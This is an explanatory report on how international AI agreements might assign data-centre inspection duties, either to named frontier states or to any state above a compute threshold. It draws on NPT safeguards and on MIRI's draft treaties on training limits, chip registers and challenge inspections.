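# Inspection duties in AI compute agreements: named states or any state above a threshold

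## What is the difference between inspecting named states and inspecting activity?

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) could limit how large a model anyone may train, or it could require states to report their largest training efforts to one another. Either way, each party would want evidence that the others comply, and some of it would probably come from inspectors with a right to enter data centres, count the chips and check how they are being used. The agreement must also specify which states have to admit inspectors. It can name them, for example the United States and China, and place the duty on those two alone. Or it can set a threshold, so that the duty falls on any state that hosts more than a certain quantity of computing equipment, or where someone trains a model above a certain scale.

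The United States and China come up in these discussions because they are the frontier states, those whose companies or agencies train the most capable AI models. Every other state is a non-frontier state, even if it has many data centres.

No AI inspection agreement is in force. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, placed the international proposals at the conceptual or early negotiation stage in April, and diplomacy since then has not given inspectors access to any data centre. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, but neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. American and Chinese officials have also discussed an emergency channel for warning each other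 of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). Researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere have begun to work on verification together, and Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) concluded in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that arrangements acceptable to both sides still need research, testing and talks with the authorities.

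### Why inspectors would look at compute

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI systems, and the chips that supply it. A training run is the computation that sets or changes a model's internal parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full capacity. At that rate, about 5,300 A100s would need ten weeks to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the size at which European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

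Chips are easier to monitor than data, algorithms and finished models because they are expensive physical objects, while the others are easy to copy and share. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that this gives governments some control over AI development that they would otherwise lack. Large-scale training often takes thousands of specialised chips in one cluster, inside a large data centre that draws a great deal of power, which gives outsiders something to detect. It is also far easier for a government to deny someone a chip than an algorithm, and computing power is simple to measure and report.

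Few firms make the hardware, too. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that chips designed by five companies (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority of the world's AI compute. TSMC manufactures roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) counts three producers of the high-bandwidth memory that these chips need, and only one producer of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print their circuits, the Dutch firm ASML. An inspectorate, the body or group of states that carries out inspections, could therefore follow new chips from a few factories to the buildings where they end up.

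Chips already in use are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten reported that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power around 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors, but may miss smaller ones. They also reported that Epoch AI's public catalogue of data centres accounted for only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it focused on large, visible sites and was not intended as a full census. Epoch AIتraced 15.7 million of the chips to a particular company. An inspectorate with legal powers would presumably find more.

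Compute is also an imperfect measure of danger. Heim and Koessler call it a crude proxy and recommend using it as an initial filter to identify models that regulators should examine more closely. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability. As Koopmanschap and Barten point out, this enables more actors to break an agreement. The sites where they could do so also become smaller and harder to find. A list of states based on today's distribution of chips would therefore gradually miss more of the states capable of a violation, while a threshold lowered to keep pace would cover more of them.

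### Thresholds, declarations and visits

A compute threshold is a quantity of FLOP or of chip capacity above which a duty applies. A FLOP threshold covers what a developer does, while a capacity threshold covers what an owner has, so a warehouse of idle chips can exceed a capacity threshold. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP applies to training. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and his successor revoked in January 2025, required American developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and also set a reporting threshold for computing clusters, at 10²⁰ operations per second. In both cases regulators relied on the companies' own figures, and Ansari notes that neither the EU nor the United States built an independent technical means of checking them.

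That would give states little reason to trust each other, and the draft agreements go further. They generally begin with a declaration, a state's formal report of its relevant facilities, chips or training runs. Most existing capacity would come under monitoring this way when a state joins. Inspectors then check the declaration on site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-technology version that could start immediately if governments granted access. Inspectors would visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras so that no chip leaves unnoticed. Checking what the chips compute is harder. In one method the paper discusses, the operator logs the work of every chip, lets inspectors test the log, and shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run.

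A routine inspection is a scheduled or regular visit to a declared site. A challenge inspection is a visit to a declared or undeclared site because somebody suspects a violation. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections. Nobody has yet tried these inspections on an unwilling data centre, but Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort, including installing special verification hardware and building a data centre that all sides trust.

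### The two triggers

A status-based duty applies to a state according to the legal category the agreement puts it in. The agreement may set that category by a list of names or by a definition with a cut-off date. An activity-based duty applies to any state once a defined activity or stock of equipment under its jurisdiction passes a threshold.

The two designs differ when the facts change but the text of the agreement does not. Suppose a state on the list scraps all its AI chips. A status-based duty to admit inspectors still binds it, pointlessly, until the parties amend the list, whereas an activity-based duty lapses. Now suppose an unlisted state builds the largest data centre in the world. It owes the inspectors nothing under the list, but under a threshold its duty begins when it crosses the line, with no new negotiation. If the threshold were high enough, both designs might cover the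 same two states on the day of signature and differ only as chips moved and new owners bought them.

Existing rules often use both. American export controls on advanced chips restrict sales to China, which is a criterion based on status, and use a chip's performance to decide whether it is covered. The performance cutoff works the same way as a compute threshold.

### Four questions inside "inspection obligations"

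People who argue over whether only the great AI powers should have inspection obligations may mean different things by "inspection obligations". The term covers at least four matters, and an agreement can settle each of them by a state's status or by its activity.

| Question | An answer by status | An answer by activity |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the rule bind? | The United States and China must keep training runs below a limit | Any state must do so once it hosts enough chips to exceed the limit |
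| Whom do inspectors visit? | The named states | Every state with a site above the threshold |
| Who inspects? | The named states send inspectors to each other | States supply staff and money in proportion to their compute |
| Who decides? | Named states hold permanent seats or vetoes | Seats or votes go to whichever states have the most compute |

The states an agreement binds, the states it inspects and the states that make decisions under it need not be the same. A limit on training could bind every party while inspectors visit only two of them, on the theory that nobody else could break it. An international staff could inspect any large data centre in the world and still report to a council that two governments control. The decision-making powers include ordering a challenge inspection, ruling that a violation took place, and moving the threshold when technology changes. A state with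 no large data centres might care much more about who holds these powers than about inspectors' visits.

Proposals differ in how much of this they settle. Scher and Thiergart suggest reading their study as an account of how the United States and China would check each other's compliance with a bilateral agreement. On that reading, the same two states are bound by the agreement, open their sites to inspection and inspect each other. The UN Scientific Advisory Board outlines a system in which any developer planning a very large training run would first notify its host government or an international body, and the owner of the chips would confirm the notice before granting access. In that system the duty depends on activity from the start, and who decides is left open.

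### Status can exempt or burden

Inspection duties based on named status can favour either strong or weak states. The best-known example in arms control, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, favours the strong because it obliges non-nuclear-weapon states to accept international safeguards but puts no such obligation on the five nuclear-weapon states. A status-based AI agreement could copy that pattern by exempting the frontier states from inspection and subjecting everyone else to it. It could also place the duty on the frontier states alone, because they train the models that worry people. Both duties are strictly status-based, but a small country's government and the Pentagon would each view the two very differently. An objection to "two classes of states" may therefore apply to only one version.

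An activity-based duty is not aimed at particular states. It applies most heavily where the most compute is, and American companies currently own most of it. Five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI could track at the end of 2025. But companies can keep their chips in other countries, and inspectors have to go where the chips are.

### Alder, Birch and Cedar

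Three invented states illustrate the consequences. Their chip holdings are given in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors with the same total computing capacity.

Alder is a frontier power with 2 million H100-equivalents, about a tenth of the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI estimates chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Birch has 100,000, and an Alder company leases most of them. Cedar has 200, in a cluster at its university. Such leasing is common in the industry. Even OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*.

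Inspectors visit only Alder under a status trigger that names the frontier states, but they also visit Birch under an activity trigger set at, say, 10,000 H100-equivalents.

If the agreement followed the nuclear model and exempted frontier states, inspectors would skip Alder but could visit Birch and even Cedar's university.

A list of frontier states would leave out Birch, because its own institutions train no frontier models, but an Alder company could run a very large training job on chips it leases there. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers could rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction to get around verification that depends on where the hardware is. Governments already have the same worry about export controls. The US Commerce Department moved on 16 November 2026 to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese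 firms can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An agreement that names states could close this gap by making Alder answerable for its companies' work abroad, but inspectors would still need Birch's permission to enter the data centre.

Cedar would not face routine inspections under the activity trigger because its 200 H100-equivalents are below the threshold. But a threshold only works if the states below it provide some information about their compute, so that someone can tell that Cedar has 200 H100-equivalents and not 20,000. Cedar might therefore have to file a declaration, and admit a challenge inspection if another party doubted the figure.

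## How does the Non-Proliferation Treaty use both status and material?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It sorts its members into two classes, only one of which must admit inspectors. Within that class, the amount and kind of nuclear material a state holds determine how much inspection it gets.

The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They apply safeguards, which are the accounting, monitoring and inspection the agency uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

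### A class that closed in 1967

The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states by a date instead of naming them. Under Article IX(3), a nuclear-weapon state is one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Five states meet this definition. According to the US Department of Energy's *The Safeguards System of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2021), the United States first tested a device in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, the United Kingdom in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state and would remain one even if it tested a device later. A country that exploded its first device in 1970 could therefore join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which must promise to have no nuclear weapons.

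The definition therefore works like a list of five names. The two classes have some duties in common and differ sharply on others.

| Article | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other parties |
|---|---|---|
| I and II (weapons) | May keep them, but must not pass them on or help others get them | Must not make, receive or seek help in making them |
| III(1) (safeguards) | No duty | Must accept safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use |
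| III(2) (exports) | May supply nuclear material and equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states only under safeguards | Same duty |
| IV (peaceful use) | Right to nuclear energy and to take part in exchanges of technology | Same right |
| VI (disarmament) | Must negotiate in good faith | Same duty |
| VIII(2) (amendments) | Each can block any amendment | Only those on the IAEA's Board of Governors can block one |

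Article III(1) covers peaceful nuclear activities on a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or "under its control anywhere", so a state cannot escape safeguards by moving its uranium to a plant it runs abroad. Similar wording in an AI agreement might cover training runs that a state's own agencies carry out on rented foreign chips. It would be harder to determine whether the state controls a private company's runs.

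The export rule gives the weapon states a part in the safeguards system. An American or Russian supplier can sell reactor fuel to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if that fuel comes under safeguards on arrival.

### How inspection follows the material

Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, but the details are in the agreements that each state concludes with the IAEA. These follow a model in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known as INFCIRC/153. Under an older type of agreement, a state accepted safeguards on specified facilities or materials, according to an IAEA comparison. Under INFCIRC/153, a state accepts them on all its peaceful nuclear material, wherever the material is.

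The method is close to bookkeeping. The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports stocks and movements to the IAEA. Inspectors then compare the books with what they find on site, by weighing containers, taking samples and checking seals and camera footage. For each period they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

Suppose a plant begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships 30 kg and finds 109 kg at the next stocktaking. One kilogram is unaccounted for. It may be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly off. Plants that handle material in bulk rarely find a difference of exactly zero, so inspectors need some idea of how large a gap should alarm them.

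A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The agency sets it at 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is 25 kg of that isotope. For uranium enriched to a lower level, which would need further enrichment for use in a bomb, it is 75 kg of uranium-235.

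Inspectors use the significant quantity as a detection goal. Unlike the thresholds in AI proposals, it does not decide whether a state has to accept safeguards, so a non-nuclear-weapon state with one kilogram of plutonium must still account to the IAEA for it. The model agreement, as quoted by NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative), gives the inspectors' aim as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". What counts as timely depends on the material. For highly enriched uranium, the goal is to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, as the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran in a July 2025 letter.

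The model agreement sets the amount of inspection by quantity, measured in effective kilograms, which give more weight to material that is closer to weapons use. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one. Uranium enriched to 1% or more counts for its weight multiplied by the square of its enrichment, so 100 kg of uranium enriched to 20% comes to four effective kilograms. A facility with no more than five effective kilograms gets at most one routine inspection a year. At a large plant that processes plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the annual maximum is 30 × √E person-days of inspection, where E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater. A plant with 400 effective kilograms could therefore receive up to 600 person-days a year, and one with four times as much could receive up to 1,200.

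States with little or no nuclear material can add a small-quantities protocol that suspends most of these procedures. However, in 2025 the IAEA could not reach a conclusion about 11 states that still used the original version of the protocol.

In 2025 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations. These figures come from its annual safeguards statement, as reported in *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, from the Egyptian outlet Sada El-Balad. Comprehensive agreements of the INFCIRC/153 type were in force in 182 of the states. The other eight were the five nuclear-weapon states and three states outside the treaty (India, Israel and Pakistan).

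The total has since risen. Madden (2026), in *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role*, put it at 192 in July, which fits with news in the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) that Guinea and Somalia had brought their agreements into force this year. (A video at the IAEA's safeguards symposium in November gave 191 states for 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).)

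Counting declared material cannot alone reveal a secret plant. States can therefore accept an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and wider access. In 2025, 138 of the 182 states had one in force. For 75 of these, the agency concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use. For the other 63, it could so far conclude this only about the declared material. Even when a state has a clear legal duty and a known stock of uranium, inspectors may be unable to check it. The IAEA could not verify Iran's previously declared highly enriched uranium, and the European Union blamed Iran's "persistent lack of cooperation".

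### The case that the treaty discriminates

Critics of the NPT start from its unequal duties, which are lighter for the states with the more dangerous activities. Germany, which may not build nuclear weapons, must account to the IAEA for the uranium in its research reactors. France may keep its nuclear weapons, yet the treaty does not require it to admit any inspectors.

That might be tolerable if other states could join the privileged class, or if the weapon states could lose their place in it. But the 1967 date shuts out every later nuclear power, however responsible its government, and the five keep their status whatever they do. Changing the definition would take an amendment approved by a majority of all the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state, so any one of the five can block it.

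The only way left to end the inequality is for the weapon states to disarm. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no timetable or target for warheads. The "strict and effective international control" it mentions would be part of a future treaty on general and complete disarmament, and no such treaty exists. The IAEA can report a non-nuclear-weapon state for diverting plutonium, but the NPT gives no inspectorate the job of checking whether the five weapon states are making progress on disarmament.

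The charge that the treaty discriminates is stronger than a complaint about unequal inspection. In 1968, the states without weapons accepted verified limits in return for a disarmament promise that nobody verifies. The parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, so the states without weapons can no longer use an approaching expiry date to press the weapon states. India, which never joined the treaty, has called it discriminatory for decades and admits IAEA inspectors only to the facilities it has specified.

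### What the non-nuclear states get in return

Defenders of the treaty point out that the inspected states gain most from inspection. South Korea and Japan, for example, each benefit from knowing that the other is not secretly building a bomb. According to the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, safeguards agreements let states use nuclear energy without causing that fear. The same checks at an American power station would do little to reassure either country, because the United States can lawfully make warheads elsewhere.

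This explains well why Article III covers only one class of states, since the article exists to detect a breach that the weapon states cannot commit. It responds poorly to the complaint about Article VI, because inspectors could do much useful work in a weapon state if its government had agreed to dismantle warheads or stop producing plutonium for them.

Inspection also has commercial drawbacks, because it takes up staff time and lets outsiders see how a plant works. All five weapon states have partly addressed this objection by opening selected civilian facilities to the IAEA, under voluntary agreements that let them withdraw material from inspection.

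Access to technology is the other benefit in the bargain. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Article III adds that safeguards must not hamper economic development. A country planning to build reactors may value this access highly, while one without such plans gets little from it. Suppliers have been reluctant to share enrichment and reprocessing technology, which could also supply a weapons programme.

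The treaty's defenders can also point to its membership. Bandarra (2026), in *No Consensus, Again*, describes the NPT as one of the most widely adhered-to security treaties and credits it with a central role in preventing proliferation. Article X lets a party leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Most governments apparently judge that they are better off inside the treaty. They may still consider its terms unfair, because the alternative to staying is having no treaty rather than a more equal one.

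### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties meet roughly every five years to review how the treaty is working. Their eleventh Review Conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome document, as the United Nations reported in *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. They last adopted one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026).

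Iran was the immediate obstacle. Anonymous diplomats told Arms Control Today (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*) that the American delegation insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected that language and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA safeguards at the time.

The imbalance between the two classes also contributed. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) partly blamed the five powers' resistance to serious disarmament talks, and the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) criticised their "intransigence". According to Inter Press Service, the final draft weakened much of the earlier language on the nuclear states' obligations,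 including disarmament. NPT News in Review reported that many delegations raised concerns about the text in their closing remarks. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, never put the draft forward for adoption, so no state had to block it formally.

The failure arose from disputes other than unequal inspection. In 2015 the United States blocked consensus over a proposal for a further conference, and at the 2022 conference Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. None of these accounts describes a breakdown over who has to accept safeguards, and the IAEA has continued to add states to the system. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) describes strong rhetorical support for the treaty but weak follow-through. Inspections have continued through 16 years of deadlock over the rest of the bargain. Even so, that experience would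 give a non-frontier state reason to distrust an AI agreement that inspected it now and promised limits on the frontier states later.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The NPT and most draft AI agreements differ most in which states they would inspect. The NPT does not require inspections of the states with the most dangerous activity, because its safeguards exist to stop other states from acquiring the same weapons. Most draft AI agreements would inspect the frontier states, because the activity to be limited takes place there. Someone who objects to an AI agreement as "another NPT" may wrongly assume that it would exempt those states.

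An arms control treaty can use thresholds without assigning states different statuses. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every party to give up chemical weapons, and it makes chemical plants above set thresholds subject to inspection in any member state.

The IAEA's figures also rest on physics, because a bomb needs a minimum amount of fissile material. Skilled designers can reduce that amount (the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, somewhat less than today's significant quantity), but not to a few grams, so the agency's figures have remained usable for decades. An AI inspectorate would have no such fixed minimum for compute, because better algorithms keep lowering the amount needed for a given ability. There is also no known quantity of FLOP at which a model becomes dangerous.

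Enrichment levels also help nuclear inspectors judge what uranium is for, because reactor fuel usually contains too little uranium-235 for a bomb. The same AI chip, however, can run a weather forecast or train a forbidden model.

Even a perfect count of chips would prove less than a perfect count of plutonium. If a government takes 8 kg of plutonium from a store and puts it in a bomb, the next stocktaking should show 8 kg missing. If it uses 10,000 chips for a forbidden training run, all 10,000 will still be in their racks when the inspectors return. IAEA-style accounting can show that nobody has moved the chips, but an AI inspectorate would also need evidence of what they computed, such as the operator's logs that Scher and Thiergart discuss.

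The status half of the NPT would be hard to copy too. Governments could agree which states had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 because a test is an event with a date. No similar event marks when a state has reached "frontier AI". Companies improve their models gradually, and governments could argue over which benchmark matters, whether an unreleased model counts, or which state a model belongs to if a company from one country trained it in another. An AI agreement could name the United States and China, but without such an event, the choice of states would be political.

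The NPT's export rule would be easier to adapt to AI. An agreement could bar every party, including frontier states, from supplying advanced chips to a state that had not accepted inspection of the data centres that would house them. Few companies make such chips, so there would be few exporters to watch. But the rule would not cover chips that a frontier state made and kept at home, just as Article III(2) does not cover a weapon state's own plutonium.

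## What do draft AI agreements ask of different states?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards artificial superintelligence, has drafted an agreement article by article. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning large training runs until people know how to build superintelligence safely. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They present the text as an example and its numbers as best guesses, and they accept that governments currently lack the political will to adopt it.

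The draft agreement is meant for every state, because a limit on only the leading states would work only while the others remained behind. The drafters estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused too and nobody else did, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. These figures depend on how far behind other countries were in 2025, but the reasoning would hold with different ones. The drafters expect the United States and China to lead the agreement and press other states to join.

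### The same thresholds for every party

Article IV applies to training by a government and anyone within its jurisdiction, and Article V applies to chips. Neither sets a different limit for frontier states.

| Activity | Duty under the 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| Training run up to 10²² FLOP | None |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Report it beforehand and obtain approval |
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
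| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Keep it in a declared facility open to inspection |

The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a tenth of the training compute at which EU law presumes systemic risk, and developers had already exceeded it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models were above the limit. A state whose companies own such models could go on running them in monitored data centres. A state without them could not train an equivalent, though it could still use any that their developers had released publicly. Applying the same cap to every state would therefore preserve part of the lead that frontier states had when it took effect.

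The cluster threshold applies at a much smaller scale. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which is more than a hobbyist would normally spend but not much for a research university. Cedar, the invented state with 200 H100-equivalents at its university, was exempt from routine inspection when the threshold was 10,000. Under this draft it would have to register its cluster and admit inspectors. Although the duty is activity-based, a threshold this low would probably cover most states that do serious AI research.

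Each party would have 120 days to find its covered clusters, place them in declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' location, type and number, with serial numbers where available. The party must update the register at least every 90 days. Companies can keep their chips, and large data centres can stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a bigger facility and use them remotely. A party must also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within its own borders, and wait for approval. Broken chips count as working ones until they are destroyed through an approved process.

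Some duties would fall on states that train no large models. Article VI brings chip factories and key inputs under monitoring, and any plant without monitoring must stop production. This would greatly affect South Korea, which makes high-bandwidth memory, and the Netherlands, where ASML makes chipmaking equipment. Sales of such equipment would require the consent of both the United States and China, even between states that had joined the agreement. Either country could therefore block a Dutch sale to a South Korean chipmaker.

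Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, poses a legal difficulty because many governments do not recognise it as a state. It is not a party to the NPT, but it accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

Article VIII has no compute threshold. It restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify, such as new training methods that need far fewer chips. Each party must assign a national agency to enforce these restrictions, so even a state with no AI chips would have duties. The restrictions are meant to keep better algorithms from making the compute thresholds less effective. But research would be much harder to inspect than a data centre, because a few people with ordinary computers could do some of the forbidden work.

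### Who may send inspectors

The parties are largely no longer equal when a training run needs approval. Under Article IV(2)(b), inspectors representing the United States and China must be physically present at the facility and approve in writing every run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

Suppose a Brazilian university wants to train a language model with 10²³ FLOP. Brazil reports the plan to the agreement's Coalition Technical Body, whose staff can examine all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors then go to the data centre and check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Either country's inspectors can refuse permission or demand changes. A company in California would need Chinese approval for the same run, and one in Shanghai would need American approval. Brazilian inspectors would have no equivalent right in either country.

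The reporting duty thus depends on what a state does, but the power to approve is tied to its status. A state that trained nothing above 10²² FLOP would never need approval, and becoming a major developer would not give a state the power to grant it.

Inspection of data centres is less clearly divided. Article V subjects declared clusters to monitoring "by the Parties", which the technical body coordinates. Parties also check each other's efforts to find and gather chips, including by visiting sites. That wording could let Brazilian officials join an inspection in Texas, but does not guarantee them a place.

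Article VII requires every party to accept continuous verification of how chips in declared clusters are used. The technical body chooses the methods, which can include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power use and reruns of declared computations to check the results. They can also include devices that let the agreement's governing council switch chips off remotely. If no available method gives enough assurance, the chips must be turned off, with inspectors confirming that they stay off.

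The technical body can adapt these checks to a site's sensitivity. A military data centre might admit fewer foreign inspectors and rely more on automated monitoring. Scher and colleagues recognise that other parties could see such differences as unfair. A country with several sensitive data centres might face lighter inspection than Cedar's university, despite having far more compute. The draft leaves the details to later decisions, so its text doesn't show how large this difference would be.

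Other articles give the United States and China further rights by name. Their officials would interview researchers in or near the restricted fields, and the two countries would supply auditors to work inside selected high-risk organisations. Both would also run their own verification programmes, and the technical body would have to give them everything it learns, including inspection results, without filtering it. Japan, India and the United Kingdom have no matching guarantee.

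The case for this arrangement is that neither frontier power is likely to trust an assessment it cannot check for itself. Scher and colleagues cite American–Soviet missile treaties, under which each side was responsible for verifying the other's compliance. The AI draft, however, would also subject many other countries to inspection without guaranteeing them the right to inspect anyone.

Article X lets any party request a challenge inspection if there is credible information about dangerous AI activity. The request goes to the Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, which must approve it by consensus. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, while a party without a seat, such as Brazil, could not. After approval, the host has 24 hours to grant access. During that time, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and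 vehicles leaving it.

The inspection team must be acceptable to both the state being inspected and the state that requested the inspection. A party can receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year, however many data centres it has, so the United States could have thousands of sites worth checking and face the same limit as a country with three.

This weakens challenge inspections where they may be needed most, since a secret project in the United States or China would probably have more chips and expertise than one elsewhere. Other measures could still expose such a project. The draft permits satellite surveillance and other intelligence gathering, forbids deliberate concealment from it, and offers asylum to whistleblowers. If China vetoed an inspection, the United States could also refuse to approve Chinese training runs. These measures could put pressure on a government that was hiding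 a project, but they would not give inspectors access to it.

### The earlier draft's international agency

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version, also bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and covers clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. It appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. But under this draft, an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) would inspect the clusters, and American and Chinese officials would have no special right to approve a run.

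Under the earlier draft, the Brazilian university would deal with that agency alone. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the university could go ahead with the run, although the agency could extend the period as often as it needed. Under the later draft, training cannot begin until the American and Chinese inspectors have both signed, so an absent inspector would delay the run.

The drafts also differ in who receives information about training runs. The ISIA would keep declared runs confidential unless it found a violation, and would then send the evidence to all parties. Under the later version, information about every declared run would go to the US and Chinese governments. Brazil might reasonably worry that two foreign governments would learn about its companies' work even if the companies followed the rules.

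The earlier draft would spread power over challenge inspections among more states. A 15-member council, with five seats reserved for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, would decide by majority, so neither the United States nor China could block an inspection on its own territory with its vote alone. As in the later draft, the host would have 24 hours to admit the team and could reject particular inspectors.

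The earlier version still treats some states differently by name. The United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom have permanent seats on the council, while other members must be elected. Those seats do not give the five the right to staff inspections or approve training runs. A government deciding whether to join could therefore object to permanent seats without objecting to special powers over inspections and training, or the reverse.

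An international agency would have to recruit people able to inspect advanced computer systems and gain the confidence of rival governments. Direct inspection by the United States and China would use existing staff and intelligence services, which may make the 2025 design quicker to start and easier for the two countries to trust. The earlier design, with its international agency, offers other countries more protection from decisions made by those two alone.

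### States that stay outside

A treaty cannot normally impose inspections on a state that has not joined it. The MIRI drafts therefore combine rewards for parties with penalties for non-parties. Under the 2025 draft, parties may buy AI chips with a presumption of approval, but requests from non-parties for chips or chipmaking equipment face a presumption of denial. Even ordinary processors made with 28-nanometre technology or better would need authorisation and tracking before a party could sell them to a non-party.

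Non-parties could still rent AI chips located in member states, where inspectors would monitor their use. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could later remove this option too. A country might then have to choose between admitting inspectors and losing most legal access to large-scale compute.

Article XII goes beyond trade restrictions. It permits "protective actions", including cyberattacks, seizure of chip clusters and military strikes, when there is credible evidence that any state, inside or outside the agreement, is trying to build superintelligence. These actions must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies, members should first try measures such as sanctions. The Executive Council reviews each action, but members do not need its permission beforehand.

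Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and US air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as precedent. The example may alarm the states they hope to attract, because Iran was already a party to the NPT and its facilities were under safeguards. A non-frontier state could conclude that joining an inspection agreement would not necessarily protect it from attack.

Leaving would also be difficult. The AI draft requires twelve months' notice, compared with three under the NPT. During that period, a departing state must transfer its covered clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to approved control or permanently disable them. This reduces the danger that a country will join, import chips and then leave to train a forbidden model. It also means that a government that joins would be putting industrial assets at risk as well as accepting inspections.

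Belfield (2024) recommends a Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which is a policy proposal rather than treaty text. Participating states would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that did not meet an international agency's safety and security standards. The agreement is modelled on the NPT rule that nuclear exports must be under safeguards.

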